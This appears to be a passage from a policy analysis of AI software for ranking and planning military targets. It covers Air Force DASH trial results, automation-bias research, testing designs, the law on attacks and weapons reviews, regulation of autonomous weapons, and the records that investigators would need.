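The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per option, a crew would need 50 minutes to read all the options for one problem, so in practice it would rely on the software's ranking and read only the top few.

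The size of the speed gain depends on how it is calculated. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, told reporters that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said that software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while a crew took about 16 minutes to produce three. By his figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. All of these figures leave out the time a crew needs to check the software's plans.

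Checking mattered because some of the plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example, reported by The War Zone, of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The weapon and the target were both real, and the plan would have looked sensible to anyone who did not think about the clouds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) pointed out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. Claude attributed the errors to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

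Claude's remarks seem to conflict with the official statement that the software was as accurate as people. Both could be true if the crews' plans were also often flawed, and results from the next round suggest that they were. The Department of War adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That estimate was made after the developers knew which answers were wrong, so the change needs to be tested on new problems.

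Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The crews may also have missed some mistakes. To count those, the testers would have to check the plans the crews accepted, and the Air Force has given no such count. Its researchers collected data on workload and teamwork, but the Air Force has published only general conclusions from that data, without figures.

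### 97 percent against 48

The task in the third round, held in September 2025, was to "generate battle courses of action", which included planning the supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. American, Canadian and British operators took part, and six companies and an Air Force team wrote the software. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that judges found 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the operators' plans. The operators took around 19 minutes and the software took less than one.

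The comparison sets the best tool against crews in general, and luck alone can make the best of several tools look better than it is. If six equally good tools each produce a valid plan 80 percent of the time, and judges assess 20 plans from each, the top tool will score about 91 percent on average. Its later results would still average 80 percent, which would disappoint a buyer who chose it for that score. This effect could explain several points of the gap in the DASH round, but hardly all 49. To work out how much, a reader would need the results for the other tools and the best crew, and the number of plans behind each percentage, but the Air Force's announcement included none of these.

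Ohlund gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution, reported in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The company behind the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The crews had to read the same pages, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered them.

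The organisers had also deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a drifting warship and investigating a strange electronic signal. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews usually work on classified networks with real performance data, but the trial used unclassified approximations so that companies could take part. The software had not used these approximations before either, but its developers had prepared it to handle them.

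So the 48 percent came from people doing unfamiliar work with unfamiliar data in a hurry, and a practised staff would probably do better. A war could still put a staff in much the same position, and software that keeps track of 20 pages of new facts would then be valuable. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help with that problem, but much weaker evidence that it would help a targeting team that has ranked nominations every day for a month.

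Weather is a particular gap because it caused the faulty plans in July. The simulation could not fully represent it, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed the earlier fault. Ohlund said that the team saw no hallucinations, but planning to use an infrared weapon in cloud is an oversight rather than an invention, so a search for hallucinations could miss it.

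More important for a headquarters, the 97 and 48 percent figures compare software with people, and neither measures how well they work together. Suppose a crew reviews 100 of the tool's plans, three of which are bad. If it corrects two of the three but spoils five good ones, 94 good plans remain, three fewer than before the review. If it corrects all three and spoils none, the review is worth having. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the trial, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The trial needed to measure whether the crews' changes improved these plans.

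Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* explains that one tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the capabilities that could do it, and a third added the supporting forces. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software, and a government program passed data between them. Space Force personnel joined the crews for the first time, and four allied countries observed.

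When tools are linked, an error in one can pass to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chain is right only 73 percent of the time. A weapons tool that receives the wrong action will still match a weapon to it, and the last tool will build a plan around the result. Testers need to know where in the chain a crew can still spot the original mistake.

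The published evidence on performance is the experience of one captain, Adam Sochia. He said a single task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time. Some of that gain may come from a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that early trends matched the previous rounds, but analysis was still under way.

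In another round in July 2026, a mixed crew under a Space Force officer used tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. This is a useful test because a plan can become unlawful or unauthorised while a crew is still reading it. New software also let developers and crews compare each trial with the baseline in real time. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part, said the data confirmed that good teaming could free up an operator's attention. Henley gives no figures for workload, speed or validity.

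### The function nobody reported testing

None of the published accounts of these rounds describes a test of "apply priorities", the model's separate function for ranking. The crews received targets or problems and decided what to do about them. Some tools in the July 2025 round used the commander's intent to rank weapons for a given target, but a tool can do that well without being able to rank the targets themselves, such as a missile launcher and a depot.

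The omission matters because the Air Force may want to have software do this job. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes an arrangement where the computer does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and a person makes some final decisions.

The closest thing to a test of priorities was Capstone 2025, part of a separate series by the same Air Force squadron, in which operators used an AI application called Maverick together with Maven Smart System. Henley, in *Capstone 2025*, reports that the operators noticed discrepancies in Maverick's targeting recommendations and told it what to prioritise, and that its recommendations then became more accurate. The operators evidently caught some errors, and being able to correct the priorities is an advantage.

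But the trial used the same scenario, targets and tasking orders every day, although conditions became more complex. By the third day, operators knew which recommendations they wanted and could adjust the tool until it produced them. To find out whether the new settings reflected the commander's priorities or merely fitted those targets, the testers would have had to freeze the settings and test them on a different scenario.

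An earlier trial, in June 2025, had a better design for measuring disagreement. Operators developed their own courses of action without relying on the software, and observers compared these with the software's. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) reports that the differences showed the value of human intuition and experience. Supporting that conclusion would require a count of the cases in which the operators were right, because a difference between two plans shows only that at least one of them might be improved. The organisers may also have expected a particular result. *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain*, also by Henley, reports that the lead officer at a similar event in December 2024 said they expected the data to show that automation helped.

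### What people do when a machine disagrees

Laboratory experiments have measured how often people give up a good judgement when a robot disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two, with 558 participants in total. Participants saw a quick series of images, each marked with a symbol for friend or enemy. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to say whether it was a friend or an enemy. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

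The robot's opinions were random, though the participants didn't know this. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. The random advice lowered their accuracy from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

The design made participants easy to sway. They had seen each image for less than a second, and someone with a faint memory may reasonably listen to another person's judgement. They also didn't have to justify the decision to a commander. A targeting team with a folder of evidence on the depot has better grounds for keeping to its own view. The participants were more like a duty officer who has glanced at a screen and has to decide about a launcher at once.

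In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, and some then saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

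If the same pattern holds in a headquarters, a short introductory course could make staff more trusting without making them better judges. The study can't establish that, because the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, who were presumably worse at recognising aircraft than air defence officers are.

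Professional experience helps people resist wrong automated suggestions, but less than one might hope. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group were correct 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 percent to 20. This result is harder to dismiss than one from students because the radiologists were doing their ordinary work on a familiar kind of image.

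Language models can have the same effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had already taken 20 hours of training in AI. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with 85 percent for the others. Reading a fluent paragraph about a patient is fairly similar to reading one about a supply depot, although medicine differs from targeting.

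### When staff reject good advice

A commander who worries only about blind trust in the software may end up with a staff that ignores it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster, whose mistakes they forgave more readily. A ranking tool will make visible mistakes in its first week, and officers may remember a grain store wrongly ranked third for longer than they remember 50 sensible entries.

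People sometimes reject software before it has made a mistake. The War Zone recounts that in tests several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced it would be dangerous. The anecdote doesn't show whether the pilot was right.

The same uncertainty applies to a more recent decision by the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used language models in every staff section during an April 2026 exercise but not to develop courses of action. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that such models don't really understand three-dimensional space. He may have been right about the tools the brigade had, but software in the third DASH round handled routes and timing well enough to produce valid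 plans. Bell did not describe a side-by-side comparison, so it is unclear whether the brigade avoided bad plans or missed good ones.

With AI, the brigade could issue a warning order, which tells units to start preparing, within half an hour of receiving its own orders. Its battalions had their orders 72 hours before a defensive battle and used the time to rehearse and build more obstacles. The staff also spent more time war-gaming. A trial should report how the staff uses the time it saves, because a headquarters gains little from producing more plans than anyone can check.

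Testers have to report how often staff accept the software's good recommendations separately from how often they accept its bad ones, because the overall acceptance rate does not show whether staff trust the software too much or too little. Staff who accept 90 percent of all recommendations may be accepting 95 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad, in which case they are exercising judgement. But they may also be accepting 90 percent of both, which would mean their review is not separating good advice from bad.

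### Remedies with some evidence

The most obvious safeguard is to have officers make their own judgement before they see the software's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this as one of three methods of making people think before accepting advice. Among 199 participants, the three methods taken together reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing an explanation did. Participants liked these methods less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

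Asking people to judge before they see the software's answer can also make them stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. They took no longer to complete the task. A first answer also gives little protection against machine advice that is presented confidently, since the participants in the experiments by Holbrook's team and by Horowitz and Kahn had all given one.

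An air component could have officers rank the targets nearest the cut line before they see the software's ranking. The officers could then discuss any large disagreement before either ranking becomes the default.

Pilots have benefited from seeing how uncertain their software is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, had 30 pilots fly a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working. The benefit depends on accurate confidence figures. An aid that overstated its confidence as much as the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program did would have misled these pilots.

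Explanations need more care. DefenseScoop reported that tools in the July 2025 DASH round often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. That confidence helps only when the ranking is right. An explanation of the plan with the infrared weapon might have cited the weapon's range and availability without mentioning cloud. A list of the factors the software has considered would be more useful, because an officer could notice that weather is missing.

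Planted errors address the difficulty of watching for something rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images like those from baggage scanners. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Users of a ranking tool that is usually right are also looking for something rare, so improving the software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Wolfe's team later reduced the misses with short bursts of practice in which search targets were common and people got immediate feedback.

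The same approach works to some extent with decision aids. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Students who saw some wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but they still did not check everything they should have. A headquarters would have to plant its errors in exercises or in a separate copy of the list, because a false entry that reached a real tasking order could kill people.

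The content of training seems to matter more than its length. The doctors' 20 hours did not protect them, whereas direct experience of wrong diagnoses changed the students' behaviour. Officers probably need to practise handling their own tool's failures, such as stale positions, double counting and missing scores, and to practise again whenever a supplier changes the model.

Another safeguard is to give the software narrower tasks. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can second-guess a tool if they still have a good sense of what its results should look like. This is plausible, but it is his judgement, not a test result.

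### A trial of the ranking itself

Most of these remedies come from medicine, aviation and laboratory work, so an air component would need to test them on its own target lists. It could have 12 crews each rank the targets of two invented campaigns, one with the software and one without it. Six crews would use the software on one campaign and six on the other. In each group, three crews would start with the software and three without it, so that neither practice nor an easier campaign could favour the software.

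The testers would plant five errors in each list the software produced. One might be a launcher with an old position and a new time stamp, and another might be a depot with a high score for supplying a corps that had already moved away. They would also mark five unusual but correct recommendations to see whether crews rejected them. Twelve crews would have 60 chances to catch an error. If they caught half, the true detection rate could be from about 37 to 63 percent, and the range would be wider if some crews were much better than others. A trial with two or three crews can therefore expose a serious problem but can't establish that a safeguard works.

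A DASH round already brings crews, developers and a simulated battle together for two weeks. To test prioritisation in one, the Air Force would need to give crews more targets than they could strike, record how crews ranked them before and after seeing the software's ranking, and publish how many of the planted errors reached the final list.

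## Legal duties that a priority score cannot discharge

A ranking measures a target's importance, which does not make an attack on it lawful. A crew could therefore catch every planted error in a trial and still send aircraft to a target that the law protects. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept its core duties as customary law, which binds every state.

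Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This probably includes the officers who draft and approve the prioritised target list, even though the duties concern attacks and sorting a list is not one. The duties fall on those people and on their state, and neither can transfer them to a program.

### Distinction

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. Under Article 52, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The supply depot meets both conditions while the northern corps depends on it. If the corps has emptied the depot and left for good, a strike may offer no advantage, although the buildings look the same from the air.

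If a target scores close to zero for its contribution to the objective, the staff should ask whether attacking it would offer a definite advantage. A high score does not establish that it would, because the score depends on the analysts having identified the object correctly.

The criteria may also give points for factors that do not make an object a lawful target. The United States holds that objects which sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exports, can be military objectives, but many of its allies disagree. A tool that awards points for lost export revenue could put a refinery near the top of a coalition's list even though some members' pilots could not lawfully bomb it.

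When there is doubt about an object that normally has a civilian use, such as a school or a house, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. The US law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, likewise directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A program that fills a gap in a target's record with an average value replaces that presumption with a guess.

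### Proportionality

The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. A priority score is not a measure of that advantage, because part of the score comes from unrelated factors. In the four-target example, about a sixth of target C's total came from urgency, but the fact that a target is about to drive away does not justify more civilian deaths.

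The total also depends on the weights the staff choose. Target A's total fell from 0.655 to 0.58 under a different set of weights that kept the priorities in the same order, although a strike on A would have achieved just as much.

Connections between targets cause larger errors. Once aircraft have cut one of the two bridges on the corps's only road, cutting the other would gain almost nothing, but it keeps its full score. If people live beside that second bridge, the harm to them could now be excessive relative to that small gain.

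The two depots raise the opposite problem. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that it would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, not part by part. On that reading, a planner may weigh the expected civilian harm against the gain from destroying both depots. If the duty staff then divert half the aircraft, most of that gain disappears, and somebody has to repeat the assessment before the remaining strike goes ahead.

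When the staff rank targets, they usually have no estimate of expected civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage, because that harm depends on the weapon, the angle and the time of day, which specialists choose later. The ranking can supply the estimate behind the score, in its original units. A lawyer can question an estimate such as "delays the crossing by 12 hours if the corps has three days of supplies", but can do little with a score of 0.7.

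### Precautions

Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

Another of its precautions requires an attacker choosing between military objectives that would offer a similar advantage to attack the one that puts civilians in least danger. The United States treats this as a qualified duty, subject to accomplishing the mission and to acceptable risk. Suppose cutting either of two bridges would close a road, and the bridge beside a clinic scores 0.61 while the one in open country scores 0.60. A planner who works down the list will attack the bridge by the clinic first and may never compare the two.

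Software could help by grouping targets that serve the same purpose and showing the expected danger to civilians for each. But it should not treat every near-tie in total score as a legal choice. Targets A and C had similar totals, but A scored well for its contribution and C for urgency, so attacking one would not necessarily achieve what attacking the other would.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so better tools can raise the standard. If a program can bring up the latest photograph of a depot in ten seconds, a planner has a weak excuse for not checking it. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse when the headquarters created the shortage by processing more targets than its staff could check.

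### The duty to cancel

People must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United Kingdom interprets this duty as applying only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. In an air component, they include the aircrew and the duty staff, who act up to three days after planners start working from the list.

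A program that continuously processes new reports may detect a change before anyone involved in the attack does. But moving a depot from number 34 to 58 on the target list does not recall an aircraft already on its way. The program would also have to identify which missions the new report affects and alert someone who can stop them.

An attack may become disproportionate because the target's military value falls, even if the expected harm to civilians stays the same. If the reinforcements divert to a southern harbour, the depot may lose most of its military value, so an attack that was proportionate in the morning may be excessive by the afternoon. A system that sends alerts only when civilians appear near a target would not flag this change.

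### The reasonable commander and the dispute over software

No treaty specifies how many civilian lives a given military gain can justify, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, a UN tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Earlier, a committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor had accepted that commanders with different backgrounds would not always agree in close cases.

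Courts judge the commander on what was known at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic over the devastation of northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue the retreating German troops.

Whether software makes commanders more or less reasonable is in dispute. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an expert commission launched by the Dutch government, Dorsey (2025) argues that decision-support systems can erode the judgement the law depends on. Proportionality involves moral and legal reasoning about a particular situation, while the software quickly produces large quantities of numbers. Dorsey expects commanders to accept those numbers too readily, to stay close to the first casualty estimate they see even after new information arrives, and, through lack of practice,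 to lose the skill of assessing proportionality.

Dorsey's main precedent is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which predates the current software. Some armed forces have used it to set the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. If the cutoff is five and each of the 60 strikes on a day's list is expected to kill four civilians, no senior commander has to review any of them, although the expected total is 240 deaths. The cutoff determines who approves a strike, but a busy staff may come to treat it as the test of legality, even though four deaths could be excessive for a minor target.

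The experiments on automation bias support the first part of this argument, since even experienced radiologists did much worse when the software's suggestion was wrong. The evidence that commanders will lose their skill is weaker, because the study Dorsey cites for it is about AI-assisted design. Dorsey's claim that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty or incomplete intelligence does not fit the Bayesian and evidential networks that researchers built to represent both.

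The counterargument is that commanders also harm civilians when they know too little. Dorsey accepts that the tools can sometimes help protect civilians and cites a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski on using AI to reduce civilian harm. Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, writing in 2024 on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accept that software can provide valuable input to legally required decisions as long as it does not replace human judgement. Herwin Meerveld and colleagues titled their 2023 article *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*.

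Much depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. If software cuts an hour's search to five minutes, the staff can spend the other 55 looking for civilians near the target, which supports the reply, or searching for 11 more targets, which supports Dorsey. Neither side has much direct evidence on how commanders make proportionality judgements with these tools, though a trial could supply some. Testers could give two groups of officers the same target folder, with a first estimate of three civilian deaths for one group and 12 for the other, then tell both that a market will be open at the time of the strike. If the groups' revised judgements stayed far apart, the first estimate would be influencing them too much.

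The reasonable commander standard allows a commander to rely on software, just as it allows reliance on an intelligence officer. But the information available to a commander includes what the headquarters knows about the tool. If a test report shows that the tool's identifications are right only 25 percent of the time from a certain viewing angle, a commander who accepts an identification from that angle without further checks is not making reasonable use of that information. A supplier's general assurance of accuracy would be a weak defence.

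### Does a ranking tool need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not define those terms, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover software that only ranks targets.

Klaudia Klonowska, whose article Dorsey cites, has argued for reviewing decision-support systems. The term "means or method" is broader than "weapon", and a tool that influences which places a force attacks is arguably part of its method of fighting. A review before purchase can also find faults that are hard to fix during a war, such as a legal check that the designers put inside the weighted sum.

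The case against requiring a legal review of ranking software starts with the fact that a list injures nobody and each attack gets its own legal assessment later. If ranking software needs a review, it is hard to say why a map or a spreadsheet does not. Some of the traditional questions, such as whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, make little sense for a list. Suppliers may also update the software every week, and a full review each time would be impractical.

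The case for review is stronger for tools that narrow what people see. Officers can still examine every target when a program sorts priorities they have entered. But if a language model reads thousands of reports and shows 60 targets, whoever does the later legal check cannot consider a safer alternative that the model left out. A sensible review would examine what the tool excludes, how it handles missing data, and whether it alerts anyone when a target's status changes. A change to the scoring method or the model would call for another review, but a new screen layout might not, unless it hid a warning.

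State practice does not settle whether Article 36 covers targeting software. Sweden and the United States both set up weapons reviews in 1974, before Additional Protocol I existed, but most parties to the protocol have no publicly known review procedure. Governments seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many have reviewed targeting software. The US Air Force requires legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons, which shows that a government can review software without deciding what Article 36 covers.

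### Which rules reach decision support

| Rule or policy | Legal force | Does it cover a separate ranking tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Law on attacks | Binding on states | Yes, through the people who use the tool |
| Article 36 review | Binding on parties to the protocol | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Probably not |
| NATO and UK principles on AI | Policy | Yes, in general terms |
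| UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No agreed rules yet | Not under the definitions in use |

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. As of March 2026, it had last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version concerns weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). With some exceptions, senior officials must review such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon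 system.

The directive lists prioritising targets among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, provided that an operator still decides which targets to engage. Such weapons generally do not need the senior review, but their design must still allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive applies less directly to a ranking program in a headquarters, because the program is not part of a weapon in the usual sense.

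CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would subject the most influential software to closer scrutiny, but the definition would need to distinguish a program that selects targets from one that sorts a list people have approved. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update and notes that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

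The directive may already have changed. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still in force. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

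Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House version left more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate text's final passage as uncertain. Such a law would affect ranking tools only if it covered the steps before a weapon is fired.

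NATO and UK policies are broader but less specific. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to six principles, including lawfulness, accountability, and explainability and traceability. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets five principles for all military AI and, for weapons, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. A 2024 defence directive, JSP 936, turns the five principles into requirements for projects. A buyer could use NATO's traceability principle to demand an explanation of how a tool ranked a depot, but none of these documents sets a standard for a good ranking.

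More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is voluntary. It calls for steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within the law, and its sponsors meant it to cover decision-support systems. UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, also deals with military AI in general and led the Secretary-General to collect submissions on the subject.

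The more detailed UN negotiations concern weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that in the last 15 hours of talks American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation.

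On 21 November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years to draft an international instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Three days later the president of the ICRC told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). That wording could include ranking software, but the appeal is not legally binding.

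The group's working definition of November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, covered a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A ranking tool alone does not meet this definition because it does not engage targets. If a headquarters connected the tool to armed drones that attacked whatever it ranked first, the combined system would meet it. If an officer had to approve each target, the system probably would not, even if the officer approved each one in five seconds without reading the folder, because a person would still have intervened. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the long focus on autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from decision-support systems, which may have more influence on how forces fight. The 2027 and 2028 talks could produce strict rules for autonomous weapons and leave this officer's decision under the general law on attacks,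 as it is now.

### What an investigator would need

Suppose aircraft bomb the building at number 34, and it turns out to be a grain store with families sheltering inside. An investigator has to establish what the commander knew and could have known at the time. The live database cannot show this, because later reports have changed it. The headquarters needs to have saved the following records as it went along:

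| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and time of arrival | Whether the staff had any sign that the building was a grain store |
| Scores, weights, limits and exclusions, with who set them | Why it ranked 34th, and whether a legal check failed |
| Versions of the software, settings and data | Whether an update changed the result |
| The list exactly as each user saw it, including warnings | What the officer could have noticed |
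| Each change to the list, with a name, time and reason | Whether a person or the program moved the target |
| When someone opened the folder, and what they approved | Whether anyone examined the evidence |

Times matter most when an investigator assesses whether the duty to cancel an attack was met. Suppose a report of families at the site arrives at 09:10, the program flags the target at 09:12, and the aircraft releases its bombs at 09:40. If the warning appeared only to a planner preparing the order for three days later, the main failure lies in how the headquarters routed its alerts. If the duty officer saw the warning and dismissed it, the investigator would instead examine why.

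An investigator can recalculate a formula's ranking from the saved formula and its inputs. A language model's ranking may not be repeatable, especially if the supplier has withdrawn the version that was used, so the headquarters has to keep the exact documents and instructions the model received and its full output. The model's written explanation should be kept only as evidence of what the officer read.

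An ordinary laptop could store a day's record of the target list. A list of 86 targets with 20 fields each holds 1,720 values, so saving it every minute would produce about 2.5 million values a day. Getting useful reasons from people is harder, because a tired officer may type "operational need" repeatedly. The staff could ask for a written reason only when someone moves a target across the cut line, overrides an exclusion or dismisses a warning.

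The armed force also needs to decide in advance who will keep the logs. If the supplier keeps them, the contract must give the force and its investigators access, including after the contract ends. Users and administrators should not be able to alter past entries without leaving a trace. Most of this material will be secret, so the public will usually depend on an investigator with the right clearances and some independence from the headquarters that chose the target.

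## Deciding how much to delegate

Before any strike, the commander has to decide how much of the target ranking to delegate to software and how much of the software's work people will check. Officials often respond to concerns about this by saying that a human always makes the final decision, which can be true of very different arrangements, including some that leave the human almost nothing to decide.

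### Four degrees of delegation

At its simplest, software sorts targets for display by the priorities the staff have already given them. The Targeting Effects Team still decides what comes first. Sorting this way saves clerical work, and anyone can undo it with a click. An error usually shows quickly, because somebody who knows the targets will notice one in the wrong place. But the sort also determines which targets appear on the first screen, so the staff should check whether anyone opens the later screens.

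Software that recommends an order drafts a ranking, which the team must accept or change before the list goes to the joint force commander. The program can compare all 86 nominations with the same guidance in seconds, which leaves officers more time to argue about the difficult ones. If the arrangement is failing, officers will make fewer and fewer changes even though the drafts have not improved, as the experiments on automation bias suggest.

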